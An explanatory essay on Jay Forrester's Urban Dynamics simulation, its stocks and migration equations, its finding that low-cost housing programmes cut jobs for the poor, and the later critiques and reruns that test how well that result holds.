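# Forrester's Urban Dynamics and the claim that well-meant social policies backfire

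## What did Forrester claim about social systems?

Jay Wright Forrester (1918–2016) was an American electrical engineer who spent his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He founded system dynamics, a method of studying companies, cities and other social systems by simulating them on a computer. In 1969 he published *Urban Dynamics*, a book about a simulated city in which building low-cost housing deepened the city's decline and left its poorest residents worse off. Forrester (1971) extended this argument to social systems in general in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*. He argued that human intuition misjudges such systems, so many government programmes achieve nothing or produce the opposite of the intended result.

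### From radar to cities

Forrester grew up on a cattle ranch in Nebraska and came to MIT as a graduate student in 1939. During the Second World War he worked on servomechanisms, devices that hold a machine on target by measuring and correcting its error. *Jay Wright Forrester* (Lane and Sterman, 2011) describes one he designed and built to keep a ship's radar antenna steady while the ship pitched and rolled. After the war he led the team that built Whirlwind, an early digital computer, and invented a form of magnetic memory that remained the industry standard for decades. By 1956 he thought the pioneering days of computing were over, and he moved to MIT's new school of management.

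System dynamics began with a puzzle from General Electric. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls that the company's household-appliance plants would work round the clock at one time and, within a few years, dismiss half of their workers. He asked how the managers decided on hiring and inventory, then applied their rules week by week in a notebook, with columns for inventories, employees and orders. Employment could swing up and down even when incoming orders were constant. The rules alone could therefore cause the trouble, although the business cycle, the obvious explanation, might also have contributed. Forrester would repeatedly look for the same kind of explanation, in which sensible people, each managing their own part of a system, together produce the problem they are all trying to solve.

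He applied the idea to cities more or less by accident. John Collins, mayor of Boston for the previous eight years, took a visiting post at MIT in 1968. Collins had had polio and needed an office in a building where a car could reach the level of the lift, and the free one was next to Forrester's, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*. Forrester had never worked on urban policy, but when Collins described Boston's troubles, he had the same feeling he used to get from executives, that the story was persuasive but not coherent. Collins then brought in half a dozen people from Boston politics and business for long discussions on Wednesday afternoons, and Forrester based his city model largely on what they told him. In an oral-history interview, InfiniteMIT's *Jay Forrester SM ’45 (Part 1)*, he remembers warning Collins that the urban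 studies library would not contain what they needed.

On 7 October 1970 Forrester testified about this work to a subcommittee on urban growth of the US House of Representatives. An edited version of the testimony, the essay on counterintuitive behaviour, appeared in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* in January 1971. Much of the essay concerns another model, of world population, resources and pollution, but its general argument rests on his earlier work on companies and the city.

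### Stocks, flows and loops

A shop that sells toilet paper illustrates the basic elements of a system dynamics model. The rolls in the shop are a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates. Deliveries and sales are *flows*, the rates at which the stock fills and drains. The stock changes only through these flows, so if the shop opens on Monday with 100 rolls, receives 40 during the week and sells 60, it ends the week with 80.

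The manager orders more when stock on the shelf looks low and less when it looks high. This is a *balancing* feedback loop, in which a change in stock triggers a response that counteracts it. Customers who see low stock may buy extra in case the shop runs out, which lowers the stock further and alarms the next customer. This is a *reinforcing* loop, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Lane and Sterman describe a reinforcing loop among firms, where buyers respond to slow deliveries by ordering further ahead and so make deliveries even slower.

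Suppose deliveries take two weeks. Because of this *delay*, a manager who forgets what is already on order will reorder every day the shelf looks bare, then receive more paper than the shop can store. The shop is also *nonlinear*, meaning that effects are not always proportional to causes. Sales rise with demand until the shelf is empty, then drop to zero however many people want to buy.

Forrester's city model had nine stocks, and most of them influenced most of the flows. Nobody can follow that in their head, although one can more or less think through the shop. A computer can do it by calculating every flow from the current stocks, updating the stocks, moving the clock forward a step and repeating.

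### Why intuition fails

Forrester starts by observing that everyone who makes a decision already uses a model. A person's mental model of a city consists of only a few selected ideas about how it works, and legislators pass laws based on such ideas. So the choice is between kinds of model, and he thought mental models had a specific weakness.

Forrester held that people describe the parts of a system fairly well but often misjudge how the parts will behave together over time. In a troubled company, people know what they are trying to do, which pressures they respond to and what they would do in a crisis. Forrester's group would build a computer model and refine it until a particular person accepted every assumption in it. He reported that the simulated system then usually behaved differently from what that person had expected. The person's beliefs about the parts contradicted their beliefs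 about the whole, and the beliefs about the parts were usually closer to the truth. A computer avoids errors of inference because it calculates what the assumptions imply.

Forrester attributed this weakness to our learning about cause and effect from simple systems. He often used the example of filling a glass with water. This involves feedback, because the rising level leads us to shut the tap, but the cause and effect are close together in time and space. In a city or a company, the cause of a problem may lie years back and in another department, and people who look close to the symptom will find a plausible cause that is really another symptom.

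Forrester's most concrete evidence came from his own classroom. *Social Systems Analysis* (Forrester, 1970), a report for the Science Council of Canada, describes a graduate course whose students spent six weeks helping to build a model of a young technology company. The simulated company grew strongly but ran into a severe crisis every five to seven years. The students then had another six weeks to soften the crises by changing the company's policies. They made about fifty changes, altering some quantities by a factor of five or more, but none substantially changed the outcome. Forrester remarked that people in a real firm would have blamed bad execution or outside events, which the students could not do with a simulated one.

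The exercise is striking, but it supports less than Forrester concluded from it. The students knew every equation and could test any idea on the computer, so more than unaided intuition failed. We also can't tell from the exercise whether a model that barely responds to fivefold changes is faithful to real companies or just rigid.

Forrester was right that computers remove errors of deduction, but they don't correct errors in the assumptions, so his argument depends mostly on the claim that people know the parts of a social system. He went so far as to say that the difficulty with social systems was not a shortage of data. Yet someone may know that cheap housing attracts newcomers without knowing whether a thousand new flats attract fifty families or five thousand, and a simulation requires that number. Forrester conceded in the InfiniteMIT interview that internal consistency "doesn't make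 it right". He added that a model becomes a powerful argument when an audience accepts every assumption, which is true if those assumptions are sound.

### Three traits of social systems

Forrester's 1971 essay claims that social systems have three characteristics that mislead people. First, they are insensitive to most of the policy changes people choose. Second, they have a few sensitive points, but not where people expect, and someone who finds one will probably push it in the wrong direction. Third, the short-run and long-run effects of a policy usually conflict. A policy that brings improvement within five to ten years tends to do damage after that, and one that helps in the long run may hurt at first.

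William Patterson, a management consultant, gave an everyday example in an early review of *Urban Dynamics*, Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*. A man who has never heard of thermostats is in an overheated building in winter and opens a window that happens to be next to the thermostat. The cold air makes the furnace turn on, and the rest of the building gets hotter. He needed to turn the thermostat's dial, a sensitive point he didn't know existed.

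Patterson used the example to argue that Forrester's models were bound to resist change because everything in them sits inside the feedback loops, like a model of the building that leaves out the dial. He concluded that the traits belong to the models and not to the world. This goes too far, because Forrester did intervene from outside by imposing new policies on the simulated city, and one of them, demolishing slum housing, changed its course a great deal. But Patterson's argument does support a narrower point, that a trait observed in a simulation has to be checked against real cities and companies before anyone attributes it to them.

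Patterson also reproduced the longer list in *Urban Dynamics*, which has seven entries:

- counterintuitive behaviour
- insensitivity to changes in many of the system's parameters (the numerical constants that describe it)
- resistance to policy changes
- a few influential pressure points
- compensation for corrective efforts applied from outside
- long-run reactions opposite to short-run ones
- a tendency to low performance

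Two of these, compensation and the drift to low performance, are not among the essay's three. Forrester used "compensation" to mean that when an outside agency starts to relieve a problem, the system's own efforts at relief slacken until the agency is providing all of it. He thought the drift to low performance came from generations of short-sighted fixes. In the Canadian report, he drew a surprisingly cheerful lesson from this drift, which was that if a system is far from its best by any standard, one can improve it in some respects without making it worse in others.

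In the shorter list, Forrester uses housing to illustrate both insensitivity and the sensitive points. His example of insensitivity is that when we build more housing, the population rises to compensate. He then says, to illustrate the sensitive points, that a city which wants to revive must have less housing. Both could be true of different outcomes, such as crowding and jobs. But a policy that leaves things as they were differs from one that makes them worse, and Forrester switches between the two with little warning.

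### Three claims in one

In his opening paragraph, Forrester refers to the "unexpected, ineffective, or detrimental results" of government programmes. The three adjectives correspond to separate claims that the effects of policies are hard to predict, that social systems often cancel those effects, and that policies often do harm. *Policy resistance*, the usual name for a system's tendency to undo a policy's intended effect, covers both cancellation and harm.

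The claims need different evidence, and the modest one about prediction does not imply the others. If people are merely bad at predicting how complex systems behave, some of their surprises should be pleasant. Forrester's conclusion that policies do harm also requires intuition to err in a consistent direction, which he says it does. He told InfiniteMIT that experience with simple systems teaches lessons that are "diametrically wrong" for complex ones. This is a much stronger psychological claim than that people get confused, and he supports it with cases from his own models.

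A simple measure keeps cancellation and harm apart. Take the gain a policy would deliver if nothing else in the system responded, and call it the intended gain. The *offset share* is the part of that gain which the system's responses undo:

offset share = amount undone ÷ intended gain

Suppose a programme would cut the number of jobless people in a city by 10,000 if nobody reacted to it, but job-seekers elsewhere hear about it, move in and don't find work.

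| Intended gain | Undone by newcomers | Net gain | Offset share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.4 | Partial success |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 1.0 | Full cancellation |
| 10,000 | 13,000 | −3,000 | 1.3 | Backfire |

A policy *backfires* when the outcome, judged by the policy's own goal, is worse than it would have been without the policy. If a recession would have added 8,000 people to the jobless count and a programme holds the rise to 2,000, the programme has not backfired. More people are jobless than the year before, but 6,000 fewer than there would have been without it.

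A *null effect* means that researchers can detect no difference between having the policy and not having it. This can happen because a response to the policy cancelled the whole gain (an offset share of 1), because there was no gain to cancel, as when the trainers in a training scheme never turn up, or because the gain was too small for the study to detect. A null effect is therefore weak evidence of policy resistance unless someone can also identify the response that cancelled the gain.

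One way to state Forrester's point about the short and the long run is that the offset share can change with time. A policy might have a share of 0.3 after five years and 1.3 after twenty. The examples in Forrester's Canadian report can also be grouped by their offset share, though he offered no measurements for any of them. He wrote that new highways seldom reduce travel time because traffic grows, and that safer cars lead to faster driving and little change in the rate of deaths. Both claims imply a share near 1. The share would be above 1 for welfare programmes that increase the number of people on welfare, or for police spending that raises crime by turning the public against the police.

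Forrester tested four kinds of programme on the simulated city (jobs for the unemployed, training, federal subsidy and low-cost housing), and in the essay he rated all four "between neutral and detrimental". When Forrester (1995) revised the text, in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, he changed "detrimental" to "highly detrimental". Both versions imply an offset share of 1 or more for every programme, so none would have even a partial benefit. Yet he also writes in the revised abstract that results are often "far short of expectations". This also describes the programme in the first row of the table, which still leaves 6,000 fewer people out of work.

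## How does the Urban Dynamics model reach its advice on housing?

Forrester set his simulated city on a fixed area of land and left out its suburbs. Any number of people can move between the city and the rest of the world. He wanted to represent what American cities have in common, so the model describes no actual city. Hennekam and Sanders (2002), in *Making Complex Network Analysis in System Dynamics*, name limited resources and relative attractiveness as the two forces that drive models of this kind. In Forrester's city, the limited resource is land, and attractiveness determines how many people move in. His advice on housing depends on these two forces and on the ageing of buildings.

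### Nine stocks

Six of the nine stocks are buildings, which pass from one stage to the next as they age. Frazier, in *An Answer From the Computer*, an account of the model in Harvard's student newspaper, gives their average lifespans:

| Stock | Average time in this stage | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| New enterprise | 12 years | Mature business |
| Mature business | 20 years | Declining industry |
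| Declining industry | 30 years | Demolition |
| Premium housing | 30 years | Worker housing |
| Worker housing | 50 years | Underemployed housing |
| Underemployed housing | 50 years | Demolition |

The other three stocks are classes of people. Managers and professionals live in premium housing. Skilled and semi-skilled workers, whom Forrester called labour, live in worker housing. The underemployed, mostly unskilled people who are out of work or work part-time, live in the oldest homes. People can move up or down between classes and in or out of the city.

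A business building provides fewer jobs as it ages, and the jobs that remain pay less. Developers build only new enterprises, premium homes and worker homes. Without a government programme, nobody builds for the underemployed, who get their housing when better-off people's homes decay.

The lifespans alone explain much of what happens later. If developers put up one business building a year for centuries, the city would settle at 12 new enterprises, 20 mature businesses and 30 declining ones at these average lifespans, so under a fifth of its business buildings would be new. A growing city has a much larger share of new buildings because most went up recently. When growth stops, the average building gets older even if nobody has made a mistake.

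### How the computer sets a rate

The model calculates most flows by multiplying a stock by a normal rate and by factors that represent current conditions. A factor of 1 leaves the normal rate unchanged. For example, new enterprises turn into mature businesses at a normal rate of about one-twelfth a year. In a boom, firms become obsolete sooner, so the factor rises above 1 and the flow speeds up.

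The arrival of underemployed people matters most for the housing result:

arrivals per year = (underemployed + labour) × normal rate × perceived attractiveness

Bartelet, in *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension*, lists the five factors that make up attractiveness:

attractiveness = upward mobility × vacant housing × public spending × jobs × housing programme

Upward mobility here means how readily underemployed people move into the labour class. Public spending is tax money spent per head. The last factor represents how strongly a programme to build low-cost housing attracts people.

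Suppose the city has 500,000 people in the two lower classes and a normal arrival rate of 5% a year. With all five factors at 1, it receives 25,000 underemployed people a year. If jobs are scarce, with a factor of 0.5, and cheap housing is plentiful, with a factor of 1.2, the product is 0.6 and arrivals drop to 15,000. If a housing programme then raises its own factor from 1 to 2, the product becomes 1.2 and arrivals rise to 30,000, although the city has no more jobs.

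The programme factor can go higher than this. *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Jarzynka, 2006), a master's essay that reran the model, shows that Forrester let the factor rise from 1 with no construction to 3 when the programme houses 5% of the underemployed each year. A new flat therefore attracts people both because it is vacant and because it belongs to a programme.

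Multiplying the factors is a strong assumption, because if any one of them falls to zero, migration stops however good the others are. Bartelet points out that a complete lack of housing would keep everyone away. The equation also has no term for how many potential migrants remain outside the city, so the supply never runs out.

People outside the city learn about changes in it slowly, so Forrester made arrivals depend on *perceived* attractiveness, which lags behind the actual value. Each year the perceived value closes a fraction of the gap. Suppose this fraction is one-twentieth and actual attractiveness jumps from 0.6 to 1.2. The perceived value is only 0.63 after one year and about 0.98 after twenty. Residents can therefore enjoy an improvement for years before most of the newcomers arrive. This delay is one way to produce the conflict between short-run and long-run effects that Forrester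 thought typical of social systems.

The full model has 118 basic equations, but Beumer, van Gameren and colleagues (1978) concluded that only 42 of its variables determine its internal dynamics. In their analysis, attractiveness and mobility come first and set the changes in labour and unemployment, which then affect housing and the number of managers. Business growth comes last. The model's results therefore depend heavily on the migration equation.

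### From growth to stagnation

Forrester ran the model for 250 simulated years with no special policies. In the first hundred years, housing, industry and the labour class grow exponentially. Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson, in *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, describe a simplified version with three stocks (business buildings, housing and population) that also grows, stagnates and decays. Existing businesses and houses lead to more of each. Jobs and homes attract people, who create demand for more of both.

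Then the land fills up. Developers can build only by tearing something down, and most buildings are still too new for that to be profitable, so construction of new enterprises falls sharply. Existing businesses age and need fewer managers, then fewer workers, and underemployed people find it harder to move up.

Homes age too, but while an ageing factory provides fewer jobs, ageing worker housing becomes housing that poor people can afford. Forrester also assumed that low-income homes hold twice as many people per unit as worker housing and four times as many as premium housing. Cheap housing therefore accumulates while jobs disappear. The cheap housing attracts underemployed people from elsewhere until something else about the city, usually the lack of work, deters them.

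Some of the cheap housing eventually gets so old that developers can profitably replace it with new enterprise. The city revives for a while, then declines again as the profitable sites run out and more homes decay. After several cycles, each weaker than the last, the city settles into an equilibrium with little new enterprise and a large underemployed population.

In this equilibrium there are more low-income homes than underemployed households. Yet Forrester described the stagnant city as having both crowded and empty homes, because people on low incomes double up to share the rent. The programmes he tested therefore started in a city with a shortage of jobs and a surplus of low-income housing.

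### The attractiveness principle

Forrester drew a general rule from the way migration works in the model. If a programme makes an area more attractive than its neighbours, people move in until other aspects have got worse and the advantage is gone. He wrote that, for any economic class, overall conditions in a city can't be much better or worse than in the places people of that class might move to or from.

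The arrivals equation illustrates this rule. Suppose migration is in balance when the product of the five factors is 0.6. If a programme doubles one factor, people will keep coming until the product of the other four has halved, which brings the product of all five back to 0.6. The offset share, measured on the city's overall appeal, is then 1.

But the principle allows particular improvements to last. A city could keep its better housing but have longer queues for work as a result. The principle also doesn't imply that the newcomers lose anything, since they moved because the city looked better than where they were. Forrester himself concluded that city programmes can succeed only if they eventually raise the quality of life in the whole country. The model can't simulate this kind of success, because conditions outside its boundary never change.

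### Four programmes

To test his four programmes, Forrester ran each for another fifty years, from year 250 to year 300. The city was already in equilibrium, so without a programme very little would have changed. This makes the comparison clean, because any lasting difference between year 250 and year 300 is an effect of the programme. Frazier describes the assumptions and results:

| Programme | What Forrester assumed | What happened in the model |
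|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Public-works jobs for the underemployed, transport to jobs outside the city, or both | More chances to move up, then much more migration; higher taxes discourage new enterprise |
| Training | 5% of the underemployed become skilled each year, at no cost to the city and with no failures | Slightly more upward mobility and new enterprise; more crowded worker housing and tighter competition for jobs |
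| Federal aid | Outside money for services such as schools and health care, with no cut in local taxes | 8% more underemployed people, 9% more of them per available job, and higher local taxes |
| Low-cost housing | Homes for 5% of the underemployed each year, paid for from outside | Heavy migration, a shrinking tax base, less new enterprise and fewer chances to move up |

In the model, federal aid raised the number of underemployed people by 8% and the number per job by 9%, which implies that the number of jobs fell by only about 1% (1.08 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 0.99). Almost all of the damage came from more people competing for those jobs.

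The training programme did leave a small gain in upward mobility, so its offset share on this measure was a little below 1. Forrester still considered even perfect training to be of questionable value to the city. That judgement depends on whether one looks at stocks or flows. In a city with a steady 100,000 underemployed residents, training 5% of them each year means 250,000 people trained over fifty years. If 5,000 newcomers replace each year's graduates, the number of underemployed people never falls, and the programme looks useless by that measure alone. Many of the people trained would still be better off, although tighter competition for skilled jobs would push some of them back down.

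### From new homes to fewer jobs

Forrester found low-cost housing the most damaging of the four. The chain of causes runs as follows:

1. An outside government pays for new homes for 5% of the underemployed each year. The construction work itself creates some jobs, and the city's taxes don't pay for the programme.
2. The homes take up land in a city that is already nearly full. New enterprise has to compete with the programme for sites.
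3. The new vacancies and the pull of the programme draw more underemployed people into the city.
4. The newcomers need more public spending per head, on police and welfare for example, and they add less to the tax base. Tax rates rise, which discourages business further.
5. Skilled workers start to leave. In the model they are indifferent to the class mix when they outnumber the underemployed two to one, but at equal numbers this factor cuts the city's appeal to them by 20%.
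6. With fewer new enterprises, the average business gets older and offers fewer jobs. More underemployed people compete for each job, and fewer of them move up into the labour class.
7. The larger underemployed population creates demand for more low-cost housing, and the chain starts again.

This is a reinforcing loop, but its growth is limited. Scarce jobs eventually discourage migrants, and shortages of land and construction workers slow the building. The programme aimed to house 5% of the underemployed a year but housed only about 2.5% on average.

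Jarzynka's rerun produced the same harm to employment, with higher unemployment among the underemployed and less upward mobility, but it also showed less crowding. If the goal was to give poor people more room, the programme at least partly succeeded and did not backfire. Whether the policy counts as a backfire therefore depends on the criterion, and Gregory Ingram, an early critic whom Frazier cites, complained that Forrester never explicitly defined his criteria for judging programmes. In Forrester's defence, extra room is worth little in a city that already has a surplus of cheap homes. But this also means he tested a housing programme in a city that, according to the model, did not need one.

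The result doesn't depend on the tenants' low incomes either. Forrester also simulated programmes that built worker housing for 2% of the labour class each year and premium housing for 5% of the managers. In Jarzynka's runs, building for any class harmed employment, especially among the underemployed. New worker housing, for example, eases crowding among workers, so the model's older worker homes decay into underemployed housing sooner. New homes of any kind also occupy land that could have held businesses.

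### Demolition and new enterprise

Forrester recommended the opposite of the housing programme. He proposed removing 5% of underemployed housing each year and using the land for new industry. Tax incentives would also encourage owners to renovate or rebuild, so that better homes would take longer to decay into cheap ones. The new businesses would provide jobs, and the tighter supply of cheap housing would prevent large numbers of migrants from moving in and taking those jobs.

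When Jarzynka ran the demolition part of this plan in Forrester's model, the underemployed population fell and the labour class grew. Unemployment among the underemployed dropped, and more of them moved up into the labour class. But the remaining low-income homes became more crowded, and more workers fell from the labour class into the underemployed. She considered the crowding a fairly minor drawback, given the initial surplus of these homes.

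*Consequences of ten urban policies in the Nashville urban dynamics model*, a 1974 study from Virginia Tech, adjusted the model's parameters to Nashville and reached similar advice. Its best set of policies combined slum demolition and new enterprise with a 10% increase in housing density over thirty years. This is weak corroboration because the study used Forrester's framework, including many of his assumptions. The density proposal is still interesting because building more homes per acre saves land for businesses without making people homeless.

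Critics called Forrester insensitive to the poor. He replied, in effect, that the poor would benefit most. Frazier reports that Forrester believed demolition and new enterprise would do more for the underemployed than any of the conventional programmes. New industry would raise incomes in their neighbourhoods, so they could afford better housing. People would still arrive to replace those who had moved up, but they would find real opportunities.

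The simulation supports only part of this claim. In it, a city with fewer cheap homes and more new businesses has a smaller underemployed class with better prospects. This doesn't show that the same people are better off, because the model counts the people in each class without tracking individuals. The number of underemployed people falls when a family finds skilled work, but also when a family leaves town because its home was demolished. Jarzynka also objects that Forrester didn't discuss the social harm of demolition, and that people in a run-down area may not want to leave it.

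The attractiveness principle makes the claim even harder to defend. If migration evens out overall conditions for each class, it should also even out the gains from demolition, with worse housing offsetting better jobs for underemployed residents. Forrester can answer that the principle applies within a class, so people who rise into the labour class escape this offset. His case that the current poor would gain therefore depends on how many of them move up before they lose their homes.

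## Does the housing result survive changes to the model?

Forrester's finding that low-cost housing leaves poor people with fewer jobs survives most of the changes critics have made to his model. It depends mainly on the assumptions that the city has no spare land and that people can move in from a country where nothing else changes. His finding that demolition helps the poor is more sensitive to changes in the model.

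The sociologist Martin Jaeckel thought people should judge a model's predictions by the assumptions that determine them. In *Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (1972), he therefore varied the rates at which buildings age, the factors that govern competition for land, and the balance between jobs for labour and jobs for the underemployed. Other critics changed the model's boundary, questioned its numbers or disagreed with Forrester about what counts as success.

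### A city with three numbers

An illustration with invented numbers helps to separate the effect of land from the effect of migration. Suppose a city has 50 homes (H), 50 jobs (J) and 50 people (P), and people move in or out until

(H/P) × (J/P) = 1

More room per person can then make up for fewer jobs per person, and the population settles at √(H × J), where H is the number of homes and J is the number of jobs. If a government builds 10 homes in a full city, they take up sites that held 10 jobs, leaving 60 homes and 40 jobs. The population becomes √(60 × 40), or about 49, so there are about 0.82 jobs per person.

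| City after building | Homes | Jobs | People | Jobs per person | Homes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with migration | 60 | 40 | 49.0 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Spare land, with migration | 60 | 50 | 54.8 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Full, no migration | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Spare land, no migration | 60 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Jobs per person fall if the city has no spare land or if people migrate in response to jobs and homes. The harm disappears only when both assumptions are removed. In the full city, new housing takes sites from employers. Migration slightly reduces the harm there, because the lost jobs deter more people than the new homes attract. With spare land and migration, no jobs are lost, but nearly five newcomers compete for the same 50 jobs. In Forrester's much more detailed model, the housing programme both took land and drew people in.

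### Beyond the city limits

Frazier reported in 1971 that some critics called the model structurally inexact because it had no suburbs. Garn and Wilson had already published a critique, *A critical look at urban dynamics* (1970), through the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Forrester's group responded with more modelling. The System Dynamics Society's list of MIT memos includes Alan Graham's 1971 "Work Suggested by the Garn Criticism". Graham also built a version of the model with a city and a suburb.

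The suburbs matter because a firm that can't find land in the city can build there, and some city residents can commute to it. Those residents would then lose fewer jobs to new city housing than they do in Forrester's model. But people without a car may not be able to reach the suburban jobs, and suburbs can also draw better-off taxpayers out of the city. So adding suburbs to the model could either weaken the housing result or strengthen it.

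The physicist Leo Kadanoff and Herbert Weinblatt tested the effect of the model's boundary more directly. Their 1972 paper, *Public Policy Conclusions from Urban Growth Models*, compared three programmes: training for unskilled people, extra jobs for skilled workers, and clearance of surplus housing to free land for industry. In Forrester's original model, only clearance reduced poverty. When they extended the model to all the nation's central cities and the migration between them, training reduced poverty too. Their third model simulated the national economy, with both cities and suburbs, and there providing jobs could also reduce poverty, although it had failed in the other two.

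Training probably did better because, when every city trains its poor residents, fewer untrained people remain to move in and replace them. Clearance still worked in the second model, which gives Forrester some support.

Kadanoff and Weinblatt didn't test low-income building, so they did not overturn the housing result. But a national building programme would remove much of the migration that produces it, because no city would become much more attractive than the others. The lower half of the table would then apply. Cities with spare land would suffer no harm, while full cities would still lose sites for business.

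Forrester assumed that an outside government paid for the homes, but he tested the programme in only one city. Jarzynka points out that federal money would go to most or all cities, so having a programme should give no single city much extra appeal. This makes Forrester's test an odd way to judge national housing efforts. He could reply that he was advising a city, and a mayor can't set national policy, but the programme he tested relied on national funding.

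Forrester's plan for revival depends on the same boundary. Alfeld, who directed MIT's urban programme from 1970 to 1975, explains in his retrospective *Urban dynamics* that a revived city takes in poor people, gives them skills and income, and sends them elsewhere to make room for more. Forrester himself noted that this described nineteenth-century America, which still had a frontier to settle. Alfeld concedes that by the late twentieth century the country had no such place left, and that urban revival might be a dream.

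### Guessed numbers

Forrester based the relationships in his model on reasoning rather than estimating them from data. John Kain, a Harvard professor whom Frazier cites, thought Forrester overstated how much available housing attracts migrants.

According to William Patterson's summary in Reason, Forrester answered such criticism by saying that social scientists measure parameters, while structure controls how a system behaves. Patterson compared this to taking a television apart and reconnecting the pieces differently. Nobody would expect a picture, even though the parts are the same.

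This is a good defence of Forrester's account of growth and stagnation, because any city with ageing buildings and limited land will eventually slow down. It is a weaker defence of his policy advice, because new housing helps poor residents in some ways and hurts them in others, and the net effect depends on how large each effect is. Structure and parameters also aren't fully separate, since setting a link's strength to zero is the same as removing it.

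We can test the effect of Kain's objection in the three-number city by replacing H/P with its square root, which roughly halves the influence of a given change in housing on migration. Jobs per person after the building programme then settle at 0.94 instead of 0.91 with spare land, and at 0.87 instead of 0.82 in the full city. The programme still does harm, but less than before.

Jarzynka tested part of the objection on Forrester's full model. She thought that the programme factor, which can triple the city's appeal to underemployed people, was too high, for several reasons:

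- The model already counted vacant homes as an attraction.
- Many cities had long waiting lists for subsidised housing, so newcomers couldn't expect to get it.
- Poor people elsewhere might not hear about the homes or be able to afford the move.
- Research on vacancy chains, the series of moves that follows when someone leaves a home, suggested that the cheapest vacancies mostly go to people who already live in the city.

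She fixed the factor at 1, so that it had no effect, and reran the programme to house 5% of the underemployed each year. The underemployed population was smaller and the employment ratio slightly better, but none of the curves changed shape. The same was true at 2.5% and 10%, so Forrester's result doesn't depend on this factor. But Kain's objection still partly holds, because she left the separate factor for vacant housing in place.

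Jarzynka also questioned the assumption that homes lose value as they age. Using census data for about 280 American metropolitan areas, she compared the median year in which homes were built with their median value. The correlation was 0.01 in 1990 and 0.13 in 2000. She counted the 2000 correlation as support for Forrester because it was statistically significant, but the year of construction explained less than 2% of the variation in values. Medians for whole metropolitan areas are also a crude way to study how individual homes change in value as they age. In any case, when she let some older homes rise into the premium class, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

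The model's results also depended heavily on how much a large underemployed class deterred skilled workers. Detroit had built little public housing and had cleared and zoned large sites for industry, yet businesses did not come, and about 60,000 lots stood empty. Jarzynka called it Forrester's ideal city. To reproduce these conditions in the model, she strengthened the deterrent effect. When the two classes were equal in number, the city lost 50% of its appeal to workers instead of Forrester's 20%, and she applied the same response to managers. Every class shrank by at least 10%, and much of the land emptied.

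She took this as support for the model, since a small change had reproduced a real city's troubles. The result also counts against Forrester's view that parameters matter little. The model can produce either a full city or a half-empty one, depending on a factor nobody has measured, so a mayor can't use it to decide which to plan for. In the half-empty city, new homes would not have to displace businesses.

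The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried to settle such questions by granting $210,000 for a two-year effort to validate the model. Alfeld recalls that the advisory committee included some of the group's harshest critics. They rejected relationships not supported by published data or solid literature, which ruled out nearly all of the model. When the group asked for alternative hypotheses to test, HUD answered that the committee's failure to correct a weak hypothesis was no evidence for it. Forrester complained that the critics were applying the habits of other kinds of modelling.

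HUD was right about the burden of proof. But its standard would also have ruled out most of the informal reasoning behind existing city programmes, and that reasoning was what Forrester had originally complained about. Modellers have since moved towards the committee's position. *Urban Modeling Traditions*, a review of research up to 2025 by O'Neill, Rahmanadad and colleagues, recommends that urban modellers prioritise calibration against data and widen their models' boundaries cautiously.

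### A city that needs homes

A more basic problem with Forrester's test was that his city started with a surplus of low-income homes. Jarzynka suspected that the surplus included condemned and abandoned buildings, because the model had no separate category for them. When she moved unlivable housing into a separate stock, the model showed a shortage instead.

She then removed the programme factor and reran the building programme. The new homes relieved crowding, but unemployment among the underemployed still rose and fewer of them moved up. She also tried smaller programmes. At 1% a year, construction just met the need for homes and did the city no great harm, though employment still worsened. This is the best evidence that the initial surplus does not fully explain the housing result.

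Rent vouchers gave a different result. Under the federal Section 8 programme, the government pays part of a poor family's rent in a privately owned home. Jarzynka simulated giving new vouchers to 2% of the underemployed each year, and in the city with a shortage they improved housing without harming employment. Vouchers use existing buildings, so they take no land from business, which fits the idea that competition for land causes much of the harm. But the vouchers used only a small share of the city's worker housing, so the programme may have been too small to have much effect.

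Demolition lost most of its benefit in the revised model. When Jarzynka removed 5% of the unlivable housing each year, the labour and underemployed populations grew a little, and almost nothing else changed. This suggests that much of the gain in Forrester's version came from removing homes people could have lived in.

Rider (1972), in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, reached a similar conclusion for RAND, a research organisation, after examining the policies over a range of parameters. As in Forrester's model, more slum demolition and less construction would drive poor people out of the city by making adequate housing unavailable. But these policies would have little effect on upward mobility, the availability of jobs or the arrival of skilled workers. If Rider was right, Forrester's advice would have harmed poor New Yorkers without bringing the promised benefit.

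The effect of a mixed policy also depends on the starting point. HOPE VI, another federal programme, replaced run-down public housing with homes for people on a range of incomes. Jarzynka represented it by combining demolition with new low-income and worker housing. This barely changed Forrester's original city, but it worsened employment in the city with a shortage. She concluded that the programme had built more homes there than the city could absorb.

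### Decline by whose standard?

In 1971 Kadanoff argued that Forrester's results follow from the goals he chose, and that they change if the city is judged by its appeal to each group. Jarzynka identifies those goals as less land used for housing and fewer underemployed people relative to labour. By this standard, a city improves when its poor residents leave, whatever happens to them afterwards.

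By Kadanoff's standard, the influx that Forrester counted as damage is also a sign that the programme offered poor people something they wanted, because migrants in the model move to the city when it becomes more attractive to them.

In the table's full city with migration, the policy lowers jobs per person by 18% and raises homes per person by 22%. It therefore backfires if the goal is employment but succeeds if the goal is more room. The product of the two ratios remains 1, so the city's overall appeal does not change.

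But overall appeal is a poor guide to choosing policies. If migration always evens it out, even a good local policy cannot raise it for long. Forrester's case for putting jobs first is reasonable where homes stand empty, but weaker where they are scarce. It hardly applies to some tenants. When Jarzynka wrote, about a third of American public housing was for elderly people, who were unlikely to escape poverty through a better job, and the model does not include age.

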